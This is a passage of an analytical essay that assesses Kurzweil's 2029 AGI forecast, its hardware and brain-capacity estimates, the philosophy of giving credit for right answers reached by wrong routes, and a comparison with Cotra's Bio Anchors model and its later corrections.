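A hardware shortfall by a factor of about eighty should have delayed the date at which $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing. On Kurzweil's current figures it did not, because he has also lowered his estimate of how much computing the brain does. *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports that he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2005 and at 10¹⁴ in his 2024 book. The new figure is 200 times lower than the one in the 2001 derivation.

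| | 2001 derivation | Kurzweil's 2024 figures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of a brain, in calculations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 200 times lower |
| What $1,000 buys in 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83 times lower |
| Share of a brain that $1,000 buys | 54% | 130% | |

If 10¹⁴ is the right figure for the brain, Kurzweil's 2001 derivation contained two large errors that nearly cancelled. Correcting only the price of computing moves the hardware date from 2023 to about 2033, while correcting only the brain estimate moves it to 2016. Correcting both gives 2023 or slightly earlier.

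Kurzweil may have had good scientific grounds for choosing a lower figure. He called his 2001 estimate "conservatively high." He also cited Moravec and others for the idea that efficiently simulating a brain region might take about a thousand times less computation than its neurons could theoretically perform. A thousandfold cut would have lowered his estimate to 2 × 10¹³, so the new figure is within a range he had already mentioned.

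But the revision was also about the size needed to keep his hardware forecast on schedule. Nobody can measure the brain's capacity in calculations per second the way Epoch AI measures chips, so little constrained his estimate. A threshold that can fall by a factor of 200 after the hardware results are in is a weak test. Someone judging the 1999 forecast should use the threshold Kurzweil used then, and by that standard the hardware is late.

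Kurzweil has given a third threshold, a trillion calculations per second, which he now says led him to 2029. His 2001 formula reaches that threshold in 2009 if he meant a trillion for $1,000, or in 2019 if he meant a trillion for one dollar, the unit on his graph, neither of which is 2029. The data he had in 2024 put a trillion per dollar between about 2025 and 2027. His account fits those later data much better than it fits the derivation he published at the time, so he was probably reconstructing the reasoning from memory.

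Some critics reject the comparison with brains altogether. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts Kurzweil's curve of computing power but disputes the animal brains he matches to points on it. The chart gives a $1,000 computer the capacity of an insect brain in 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, pick out one kind of flower and find its way home, but Piekniewski wrote that the most advanced military drones still needed a remote pilot in 2024. He concluded that progress was at least two decades behind Kurzweil's schedule and that nobody should expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s.

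The bee is a good test because people can observe what it does, but not its calculations per second. But the robot bee could be missing because $1,000 computers lacked the capacity or because nobody had written the software, and Piekniewski's example can't show which. His date for human-like intelligence also assumes that machines will match animals in order of brain size, from insects to people. They haven't followed that order, since AI has solved open problems in mathematics that no bee, mouse or dog could understand. This also counts against Kurzweil's chart, because if the order of the animals on it doesn't predict which abilities come first, there is less reason to trust its "human" point as a guide to when AGI will arrive.

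### Scanning brains and training networks

The plan to copy the brain has done worst. Kurzweil expected maps of every relevant neuron and connection in the human brain by the third decade of the century. In 2024 researchers published a full wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 700,000 times as many by Kurzweil's count, and nobody has made a comparable map of one.

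From the beginning, Kurzweil's schedule left almost no time for turning the best brain scans into software. He thought the most practical way to capture every important detail was to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries, and he expected such robots by around 2030. His preferred scanner would therefore have arrived about a year after the machine it was supposed to help build. He also listed other methods, such as slicing and scanning a frozen brain, so the plan was not contradictory.

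Language model developers took another route. They start with a large network of simple artificial neurons whose connections have random strengths. They feed it text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the connections after each attempt to make the right answer slightly more likely. After enough text, the network can answer questions, translate and write programs. The developers don't need to know how a brain, or even their own network, handles grammar.

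In his 2024 book, Kurzweil describes this as one of the approach's key advantages, because it lets people solve problems "without understanding them". He traces the idea to Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network at Cornell. Kurzweil visited him in 1964 and found that the machine could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that more layers of neurons would fix this, but died in 1971 before he could test it. Networks with many layers did not become practical until hardware improved. Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a dollar buys grew about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and says this made the computing and examples that such networks need affordable.

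This history supports the hardware half of his argument, since cheaper computing made the difference, as he had said it would. It undermines the software half, because Rosenblatt had the essential idea in 1964, long before anyone could scan a brain in detail, and Kurzweil himself says that people devised the method before they knew much about how biological networks are organised.

The brain gave engineers the general idea for artificial neural networks decades ago, but Kurzweil's schedule depended on a stream of new discoveries from brain scanning. His defenders can reply that the networks are still copies of the brain in a loose sense, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he did expect computers to use "biologically inspired models". But he added that people would devise them "largely by understanding how the brain works". In 2001 he also contrasted the simplified neurons in many networks of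 the time with newer, much more detailed ones, and he expected the detail to matter. The networks that succeeded use simplified neurons in far greater numbers.

This matters for the timing because brain scanning was the only part of the derivation that was supposed to take until 2029. If AGI arrives that year, progress in brain scanning won't explain the timing, though the price of computing still might.

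### Machines that learn by reading

Before discussing brain scanning in the 2001 essay, Kurzweil described another way to get the software that was much closer to what happened. He wrote that people would "evolve and train" systems of massively parallel neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and model knowledge. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century. People would then have them read all the world's literature, including books, magazines and scientific journals, and eventually they would gather knowledge from the web on their own.

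For 2001, this is a very good description of a language model. The networks were unfashionable then, and by Kurzweil's account researchers largely ignored them until the mid-2010s. He was also roughly right about the date. He told the TED audience in 2024 that large language models had started to work well about two years earlier, which is slightly after the decade he named.

But he had the order of events backwards. He expected engineers to build a machine that could understand what it read and then give it a library, whereas language models learn to understand by reading the library. *The human mind and AI are now closer than ever* quotes a passage from Kurzweil's latest book explaining that they pick up meaning from the contexts in which people use words, rather than from a dictionary or a grammar book. A computer with a brain's speed is a sensible threshold if machines must understand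 before they read, because the hard part is then designing the machine. But if understanding comes from reading, the total computing used in training matters at least as much as the speed of the finished machine, and the 2001 derivation sets a threshold only for speed.

Kurzweil also saw that what one machine learned could be copied to others. His company had spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, using thousands of hours of recordings, and a customer could then download the result in seconds. AI companies now do the same on a much larger scale, training a model once and running copies of it for millions of people. A company can therefore justify spending far more than $1,000 on a training run. Kurzweil could have predicted huge training budgets from this premise, but he kept calculating how much computing an individual could buy.

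Kurzweil's later talks come closer to how progress has worked. In the one transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he multiplies the gains in hardware by the gains in software to get the total gain. The 2001 derivation instead treats software as something engineers will either have or not have, so it doesn't account for algorithmic progress, the steady fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

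Kurzweil thus described most of the method that succeeded but ranked it below the one that failed. In 2001 he called training neural networks on text one of several "compelling scenarios", and reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling". Seven years later, in Scientific American, he again described networks that organise themselves as they learn, then wrote that people would ultimately program intelligence by copying the human brain. He deserves credit for describing machines that read. But he gave no separate estimate of how long training on text would take to reach human-level intelligence, so neither that method nor brain scanning produced the 2029 date.

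### A hundredfold error and six years

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that his estimate of the brain might be badly wrong. Even an error of several orders of magnitude, he wrote, would shift his prediction by only a few years. His formula bears this out. Suppose the brain needs 100 times as much computing as he thought, or 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. That number is 10 to the power 18.30, so the year has to satisfy

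6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11 = 18.30

Adding 11 and dividing by 6 gives 4.88 for the power of 3.4, which makes Y about 2029.6. This delays the hardware date by about six years, from late 2023 to the middle of 2029. If the brain needs 100 times less computation than he thought, the date moves about six years earlier, to 2017.

The small shift depends on the fast growth built into the formula. With slower growth, the same mistake costs more time.

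| Capacity of a brain, in calculations per second | Kurzweil's 2001 formula | Doubling every 16 months, from his 2023 figure | Growing 49% a year, from Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2029 | 2042 | 2049 |

A hundredfold error costs about nine years at Kurzweil's later rate and between eleven and twelve at Epoch AI's.

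A defender can call this the method's best feature. Nobody in 2001 knew the brain's capacity to within a factor of 100, but Kurzweil did not need to know it, because on a steep enough curve even a poor guess about the threshold gives a usable date. Someone extrapolating linearly would have expected a brain 100 times as demanding to take 100 times as long, and would have been wrong by centuries. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level hardware within a few decades would have held under almost any reasonable estimate of the brain's capacity, which is a real advantage of exponential extrapolation over most of the alternatives available in 1999.

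The same arithmetic, however, makes a correct date very weak evidence for the brain estimate. Three people who accept the 2001 formula but put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁴, 2 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁸ would get hardware dates of 2017, 2023 and 2029. If AGI arrives at the end of 2029, all three can claim a correct forecast if they allowed about twelve years, six years and a few months, respectively, for the software. Kurzweil never derived the time that software needs, so his argument doesn't rule out any of them. AGI in 2029 would be about equally probable on each estimate, so its arrival would give a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them, even though the lowest and highest differ by a factor of 10,000.

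The defender's reading holds only for the estimate of the brain. The method can tolerate a poor estimate there, but not a wrong growth rate or software that takes twenty years longer than the hardware. The second reading is stronger on whether a hit in 2029 would confirm Kurzweil's premises. He now leaves even his new estimate open to revision. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, he writes in his latest book that if 10¹⁴ calculations per second prove too few, computers will "soon" be able to simulate the proteins in every neuron.

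## When a right answer reached by a wrong route earns credit

If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have reached a true conclusion through at least two false steps. Computing got cheaper more slowly than his formula predicted, and nobody copied the brain. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether someone who reasons like this can know the conclusion or has only reached it by luck. Their arguments help identify which errors ruin a piece of reasoning.

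### Knowledge from a false premise

Many philosophers once defined knowledge as a true belief held for good reasons. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a paper with two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but it wasn't knowledge.

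An obvious fix is to add a rule that knowledge can't rest on a false step. The rule excludes Smith's belief, because he reasoned from the false claim that Jones would get the job, and it would exclude Kurzweil's too.

The rule may be too strict. *Revisiting knowledge from Falsehood* (Rodrigues, 2017) retells a counterexample that the philosopher Ted Warfield gave in 2005. A speaker counts 53 people in his audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has counted one person twice, so there are only 52. Surely he still knows that he has enough handouts. A truth close to his mistake, that about 53 people are present, supports the same conclusion.

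Kurzweil's price forecast has a nearby truth of this kind, but it supports a looser conclusion than his. His formula overestimated what $1,000 would buy in 2023 by a factor of about 83, so it is true that $1,000 would buy at least a hundredth of what he predicted. At that price, a machine with the capacity he assumed for the brain costs less than $200,000. Companies could therefore still afford such a machine before 2029, but the error seriously undermines an exact date, since correcting it moves the $1,000 machine from 2023 to about 2033. Warfield's speaker could have miscounted by 47 people and still had enough handouts, whereas naming a single year is more like concluding that he needs exactly 53.

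Peter Klein gave a fuller account in 2008. He held that a false belief can yield knowledge only if the person is justified in holding it and it leads them to the conclusion. The false belief must also entail a truth that would justify the conclusion by itself, and the person's grounds for the false belief must support that truth as well. In one of his examples, a girl's parents tell her that Santa will put presents under the tree, and she concludes that there will be presents on Christmas morning. Her belief about Santa entails that someone will put presents there, which is true and enough to justify her conclusion.

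Kurzweil's belief about copying the brain looks at first like the false belief in the Santa example. He believed that engineers would have the software for intelligence by 2029 because they would copy it from brain scans. This entails the weaker claim that they would have the software by then, whatever the method. If AGI arrives by 2029, the weaker claim is the nearby truth, and his conclusion follows from it together with affordable hardware.

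The comparison fails because Kurzweil lacked evidence as good as the girl's. Her parents buy the presents, so their word is good evidence that presents will appear, whoever delivers them. Kurzweil's trends in brain scanning didn't justify 2029 even for copying the brain, because he had no threshold for how good the scanning had to be, and they were no evidence of how long another method would take. To pass Klein's test, he would have needed evidence in 1999 for a true claim such as "some way of producing the software will succeed about six years after the hardware is ready". He had evidence that software would improve, but none for the six-year gap.

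Rodrigues doubts that a falsehood ever yields knowledge. He describes a man who sees what looks like a dog in his sister's garden and then hears from her that she has bought a dog that lives outside. The man concludes that there is a dog in the garden. He is right, but the dog is in its kennel and what he saw was a toy. He would still know about the dog without the sighting, because his sister told him, but he wouldn't know from the sighting alone. Rodrigues concludes that the man's knowledge comes from the true information, and *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* defends a similar view. Whether or not this view is right about Klein's cases, removing one premise at a time is a good way to find out what an argument depends on.

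### Sommerfeld's formula

False scientific theories can give answers far more exact than a head count. In *Can Inferences Sometimes Lead to Knowledge Even if Their Premises Are False?*, Schwitzgebel (2008) is inclined to say that scientists learn about observable things from atomic models even when some crucial statements in those models are false. One such model produced perhaps the most surprising success of this kind in physics.

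Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, because its electron can have only certain energies. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the main pattern with a model in which the electron circles the nucleus in fixed orbits. But a good spectroscope shows that each line of light is really two or more lines very close together. Bohr's model couldn't account for this fine structure. As Vickers, in *Sommerfeld’s Miracle*, explains, Arnold Sommerfeld extended the model between 1913 and 1916. He made the orbits elliptical, added a second whole number to specify which ellipses were possible, and applied Einstein's relativity, in which the electron's mass changes as it speeds up and slows down. He got this formula for the energies:

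E = mc² × [1 + (αZ)² / (r + √(k² − (αZ)²))²]^(−1/2)

Here m is the electron's rest mass, c is the speed of light, Z is the number of protons in the nucleus, and α is a constant of about 1/137. The whole numbers r and k describe the orbit. Hydrogen's second energy level, for example, has one orbit with r = 1 and k = 1 and another with r = 0 and k = 2. Bohr's model gives both orbits the same energy, but in Sommerfeld's formula their energies differ by about 1/75,000 of the energy that binds the electron to the atom.

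In 1928 Paul Dirac's new quantum theory led to exactly the same formula. In Dirac's theory the electron has no orbit of the kind Sommerfeld imagined, but it does have spin, a built-in angular momentum that physicists usually give as the cause of the fine structure. Sommerfeld had derived the right formula from orbits that don't exist, and without spin.

Most physicists who have discussed Sommerfeld's correct result attribute it to luck. Ralph Kronig called it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". A common explanation is that Sommerfeld's two errors, using the wrong mechanics and leaving out spin, happened to cancel.

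Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, tests that explanation by correcting one error without the other. If two errors cancel, fixing only one should make the answer wrong. When he replaced the old conditions on the orbits with the modern ones in the simpler theory without relativity, the energies came out the same, so no errors were cancelling there. With relativity included, however, the physicist Stefan Keppeler found that the same correction does spoil the formula unless spin is added too. Vickers replies that Keppeler was using an approximate theory in which spin means something different, and that nobody can remove spin from Dirac's full theory to see what happens. He thinks the slow turning of Sommerfeld's ellipses plays the same mathematical role as spin in Dirac's theory. If so, Sommerfeld was wrong about what the atom is like but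 right about the structure that produces the formula. The reply is plausible, though his evidence against cancellation is more direct in the simpler case.

By the same check, Kurzweil's errors about computing prices and the brain's capacity cancel out if his current figure for the brain is right, because correcting only one of them makes his hardware date wrong. There is no sign that he got a deeper structure right without realising it.

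### Finding the assumptions that did the work

Sommerfeld's success is a problem for scientific realists, who hold that theories make precise, surprising predictions because they are at least roughly true. Many realists, following Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, answer that a successful prediction supports only the assumptions it depends on, and that the theory's other assumptions may be false.

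Deciding whether a right answer reached by a wrong route earns credit requires a way to tell which assumptions were needed to reach it. In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers quotes a test from Psillos, under which an assumption is indispensable if the others can't produce the prediction without it and no other available assumption could replace it.

It is often unclear what should count as available. An assumption is usually stronger than the argument needs, as "the passengers are 50 kg too heavy" includes the weaker claim "the passengers are too heavy". Vickers suggests giving credit only to the weakest claim that still produces the prediction. But a person can always weaken a theory to "things behave as if this theory were true", which produces all the same predictions without explaining them. Realists have to rule out that move, but they disagree on how.

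Even when every step of a derivation is written out, specialists can be unsure which assumptions deserve credit for a correct prediction. In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff derived a formula for how light spreads after passing through a hole in a screen. He assumed that the screen doesn't disturb the light in the hole and that there is no light immediately behind the screen. Saatsi and Vickers (2011), in *Miraculous Success?*, point out that these assumptions contradict each other and differ greatly from how light behaves at the hole. The formula is still extremely accurate when the hole is several wavelengths wide. They concluded that its success came from false assumptions. Vickers later withdrew that conclusion because the prediction might depend on only part of what Kirchhoff assumed, and that part might be true. He called identifying that part a complex technical problem.

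Kurzweil's argument is much looser than Kirchhoff's, so a removal test on it can give only a rough answer. Without brain reverse-engineering, his argument supports a date in the early 2020s for cheap hardware, but not 2029. That was his date for the software, and copying the brain was his main plan for getting it. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, he called perceiving and responding to emotion the most complex thing people do and made it the "primary target" of reverse-engineering.

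Kurzweil had a fallback argument, based on general progress in software. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially. In a longer reply to critics, reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, he argued that software was becoming more effective and efficient at an accelerating rate, though it took longer to double than hardware. He then offered reverse-engineering as a further "game plan". General progress in software is a reasonable substitute for brain scanning in an argument that machines will eventually reach human level, but not in an argument that they will do so by 2029, because it has no threshold either.

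Removing the growth in computing does more damage to the forecast, because the argument would no longer support 2029 or any date near it. By Kurzweil's formula, a machine matching his estimate of the brain's capacity would have cost $8 billion in 2000, and at constant prices it would cost the same today. Researchers would also have struggled to turn brain scans into working models, which takes a great deal of computing.

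By Psillos's test, then, Kurzweil needed both assumptions, but only the one about computing matters to how AI developed. Companies could have built language models in much the same way without better brain scans, but they couldn't have paid for them if computing hadn't become cheaper. By Kurzweil's figures, chips that cost $100 million in 2023 would have cost about $1.1 trillion at 2005 prices.

Brain scanning may still have helped Kurzweil, much as a false belief about the eye helped eighteenth-century telescope makers. Simple lenses put coloured fringes around an image. Chester Moor Hall and John Dollond thought the eye avoids this by combining two materials that bend light differently, so they combined two kinds of glass, and it worked. But the eye doesn't remove the fringes, and the brain has to correct for them. Vickers argues that the lens makers got the idea from their false belief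 but made the lens using their knowledge of how light passes through glass. The brain likewise gave Kurzweil a good reason to think that a physical machine can be intelligent, but that supports only the vague prediction that some method will work one day.

Even for computing, Kurzweil earns only qualified credit. He was right that his price curve would be important to AI, but partly for the wrong reason, because the curve now matters more for the cost of training than for the speed of the finished machine. This is a modest example of a problem in the philosophy of science. Some realists say that the mathematical structure of a successful theory survives when scientists replace the rest, but Stemeroff (2022) objects that a structure represents something physical only within a wider theoretical framework, which may not survive.

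### Changing the facts

In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, Armstrong (2012) proposes another way to examine forecasts that extend a trend without explaining it. He imagines worlds in which history went differently and asks whether the forecast and the outcome would still change together. A model is suspect if the outcome could easily change while the trend stays the same, or if the trend, and the forecast with it, could easily change while the outcome stays the same.

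Armstrong's deliberately silly example is a theory that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his 95 theses in 1517. If an asteroid had landed in the English Channel in 1600, the theory would have made the same prediction, but the West would not have become dominant. If a similar monk had protested in 1217 and been ignored, the theory would have predicted Western dominance in 1617, but the actual date would not have changed. Defenders of the theory would object that they had assumed a literate public, printing presses and no asteroids. Armstrong welcomes this objection because it makes them state the causes they were relying on.

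Armstrong finds that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns fails because it extends a trend that begins with the evolution of life, and a different climate or a few more asteroids could have changed the timing of evolution enormously. Moore's law does much better. He imagines history without Intel, with scarce silicon, or with a key manufacturing technique delayed, and can't see that any of these changes would clearly have stopped computers from improving.

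The 2029 forecast doesn't depend on the history of life, so it should be tested separately. Suppose researchers had gone on neglecting large neural networks for another fifteen years, or investors had refused to pay for billion-dollar training runs. In either case, Kurzweil would have published the same date in 1999, but AGI would probably have arrived later.

If Rosenblatt had lived and had shown in the 1970s that networks with more layers worked, AGI would probably not have come decades sooner, because computers were far too slow to train anything like a modern language model. This counts in Kurzweil's favour, since it suggests that the price of computing set a limit that a good idea couldn't remove.

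Suppose brain scanners had stopped improving in 1995. Kurzweil would have lost his best argument for the software part of his forecast and would presumably have given a later date or a wider range. The forecast fails in this direction too, because it would have changed even though language models would have developed in much the same way.

Armstrong himself calls the test informal and subjective, and one reader objected that people with a poor understanding of causes will imagine poor alternatives. Another suggested that Moore's law looks sturdy only because about 25 doublings support it. Almost any forecast would also fail if every imaginable disaster counted, so LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency* requires the alternative worlds to be likely ones. Even then, a pass or a fail is too crude for a forecast that accounts for some of the relevant facts but not others.

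### A rule for giving credit

A better rule is to give a method credit for a result to the extent that the result would have changed if the relevant facts had been different. For a forecast, those are the facts that determine when the event happens.

The date Kurzweil's formula gives depends closely on one such fact, how fast the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles. Getting from the 2000 level to his estimate of the brain takes about 23 doublings, at roughly one a year. If the trend had pointed to one doubling every two years, the formula would have given about 2046 for the hardware instead of 2023. AGI would very likely have come later too.

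| If this had been different | Kurzweil's 1999 forecast | Arrival of AGI | Credit for a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing got cheaper half as fast | Much later | Later | Yes |
| Brain scanners stopped improving | Later, or less exact | Little change | None |
| Training networks on text didn't work | No change | Probably later | None |
| Companies refused to pay for huge training runs | No change | Probably later | None |

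Under the rule, the 1999 calculation earns more credit than Kurzweil's decision to stand by its result. When computing fell behind his formula, he lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power and kept the date. From then on, the date no longer depended on the pace of computing, the one fact he had originally based it on.

The rule also fits what Vickers says about sensitivity. Someone who gets the sun's position slightly wrong will get the length of an eclipse wrong, so an exact prediction of an eclipse is strong evidence for the astronomy behind it. Several assumptions lead to Sommerfeld's formula, so its success is weaker evidence for any one of them. Vickers therefore recommends raising confidence in the mathematics far more than in the orbits. By the same reasoning, if Kurzweil's forecast comes true in 2029, that should raise confidence in the price trend far more than in his estimate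 of the brain, because his date was much less sensitive to that estimate.

Many forecasters would reject this and judge a forecast by its accuracy alone. People consult forecasts to learn what will happen, and a good explanation is no use if the prediction is wrong. It is also easier to improve an explanation afterwards than a date. A trend can also capture causes that nobody has identified. A reader of Armstrong's post gives the example of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which found no trace of the ether that light was supposed to travel through. The experiment needed extremely fine screws, which probably didn't exist a century earlier. Someone extrapolating the general growth of technology might have dated it fairly well without knowing it depended on screws. On this view, that person would still deserve credit for the date, and Kurzweil shouldn't lose credit for expecting brain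 scans.

This is right about how to score the forecast. If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's date was correct, and nothing about brain scanning can change that. It is also right about methods with long records. Physicists can trust Kirchhoff's formula without settling why it works, because they have compared it with measurements and know roughly where it stops being accurate. Similarly, a forecasting method that succeeded many times, in varied conditions, would have shown that its forecasts follow the facts.

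Kurzweil's method has no track record for predicting the arrival of AGI, which can happen only once. Even an accurate date can't show whether he would still have been right if computing had improved more slowly or neural networks had failed. Examining his reasoning substitutes for the missing results, and it should count for less as results accumulate. Anyone who wants to reuse the method also needs to know which part to keep. Someone judging by accuracy alone would have as much reason to copy his plan for the software as his price curve.

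Outcome bias can distort such an examination, so it is best to decide now, before anyone knows the outcome, which facts the forecast followed.

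## A comparison case: Bio Anchors, with sounder premises and a later date

Kurzweil may turn out to have reached the right date by partly false reasoning. Ajeya Cotra built the Bio Anchors model in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI. She avoided several of Kurzweil's mistakes, but her median date now looks about twenty years too late to many forecasters. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places both forecasts in one line of work. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and Cotra's more careful calculation later gave 2050.

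Her test differs from Kurzweil's. She was predicting when transformative AI would arrive, which she described to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. She defined that impact as making economic growth ten times faster.

### How the model worked

Cotra began with the number of calculations needed to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so she combined six guesses from biology. The lowest was roughly the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The highest was the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, almost all of it in nematode worms. Another guess used a neural network the size of the human genome, and the other three used a brain-sized network learning tasks that take seconds, weeks or years.

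*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses round figures to show why training the brain-sized networks takes so many operations. The network performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, and training adjusts it 10¹³ times. If each adjustment takes one second of the network's activity, the total is 10²⁹ operations. If it takes a week, the total is about 6 × 10³⁴, and if it takes a year, about 3 × 10³⁶.

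Cotra's combined estimate covered more than twenty orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she divided 90 percent of the probability among the six guesses and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Daniel Kokotajlo says in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that she gave even odds that 10³⁵ operations would be enough.

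Then she estimated how much effective compute a developer could afford each year, based on the money available for a training run, the price of computing and algorithmic progress. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the first estimate's probability distribution that lies at or below the effective compute available by then. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports the resulting chances as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

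Cotra's figure for running a brain-sized network is within a factor of two of the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil used in 2001. But while Kurzweil asked when $1,000 would buy a machine to run such a network, Cotra asked when a large developer could afford to train one, and she allowed for growing budgets and better algorithms. Her premises are better for forecasting systems that learn from data, and they led her to a date more than twenty years later than his.

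### The error in algorithmic progress

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that most of the model has held up. AI improved largely because developers used more compute, as Cotra had assumed, and researchers could express the gain from better methods as an equivalent increase in compute. He finds that her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and he now accepts a figure of about 200 percent, a threefold gain.

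Cotra had little evidence, and her main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. By 2019, matching the best system of 2012 took 44 times less compute, which they summarised as a halving every sixteen months. That is a gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, or a gain of 26 to 41 percent a year. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but not yet on transformative AI, which might also need progress on several separate problems. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and that readers might want to change it.

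Her adjustment went the wrong way. Alexander writes that later research found efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made most of the simple improvements. Classifying images was an easy task by then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months.

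These newer figures are less certain than their agreement suggests. Alexander's comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 report card on a later version of the model. Crox notes that Epoch AI's estimate rests on limited data and can't fully separate better algorithms from better training data. Still, measured by halving time, even the slowest of the three estimates is more than twice as fast as the top of Cotra's range.

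### The gap and the rate

A simple formula shows why this one input mattered so much:

years to the target = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

In 2020, the most advanced AI, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. A target of 10³⁵ is twelve orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ 3.6) and reaches the target in about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and gets there in about 12 years.

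Those are Alexander's figures for what forecasters expected and what happened. The report card itself, Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, gives different ones.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Source of the figure | Years to close a gap of 12 | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Expected, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | Expected, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
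| 10.7-fold | Actual, according to Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | Actual, according to Crox | 11 | 2031 |

The disagreement about actual growth hardly matters, but the one about expected growth makes a difference of almost nine years. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in compute before algorithmic progress, so he may have put the same number in two places. Crox's 2.5 fits a median around 2050 better. The match is rough because Cotra did not assume constant growth and the 2.5 comes from the later model.

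An error in the growth rate moves the forecast date more than an error of the same size in the target, because it compounds every year. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a target three times too high delays the forecast by less than eleven months. But if the yearly growth factor is three times what the forecaster assumes, the forecast of effective compute is too low by a factor of 3 after one year, 9 after two and about 530,000 after twelve. At 3.6-fold growth, Cotra would have had to set the target about 300,000 times too high to delay the forecast by as many years as the growth-rate error did on Alexander's figures.

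*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put superforecasters' tournament forecasts of hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency into Cotra's model without changing her target. This moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090.

This also explains why the strangest part of the model had little effect on its forecast. Critics mocked the model's use of nematodes, but its extreme guesses roughly cancelled out. Alexander reports that the result barely changes when only the most plausible guess is kept, a brain-sized network learning tasks that take hours to days. At 3.6-fold annual growth, even a hundredfold change in the target moves the date by less than four years.

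Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had found the weakness earlier. He noted that Cotra gave the target a wide range but used a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress, which made the model's range of dates too narrow. Under the simple formula, a forecaster unsure whether effective compute would grow 2.5-fold or 12-fold a year should have expected a wait of anywhere from 11 to 30 years.

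### What the corrected model gives

Crox updated Tom Davidson's 2023 model rather than Bio Anchors itself. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson describes the model as inspired by Cotra's framework. He added the effect of AI helping with AI research, and his test was whether AI could do essentially every task in the economy. Alexander writes that current growth figures move this model's date to 2030, but Crox had to change more than the growth figures to get that date.

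| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute target | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over three scenarios | 2030 |

Crox lowered the target from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000, because he judged that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. He says this figure is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1 to 10 percent reasonable. So measurements alone bring the date to late 2034, and the last few years of the shift depend on that estimate. The estimate may be right, but Crox made it when many people already expected AGI around 2030.

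The table is consistent with the point about growth rates, even though changing the target moved the date further. It took a 5,000-fold change in the target to move the date eight years, while a change of about fivefold in yearly growth moved it more than five years.

Crox's settings also suggest that algorithmic progress was only about half of the problem in Davidson's version, in which algorithms became about 25% more efficient each year and training compute roughly doubled. The measured annual growth was about 3-fold for algorithms and 4- to 5-fold for compute, so the model was too low on each by a factor of two or a little more. Alexander's praise for the spending forecast is fair, because training spending grew 1.9-fold a year in the model and about 2.5-fold in reality. But chips also improved faster than the model assumed, and several modest errors in the same direction multiplied into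 a large one. Alexander's lesson that one bad estimate can ruin a whole project fits his own figures better than Crox's.

### Yudkowsky's objection

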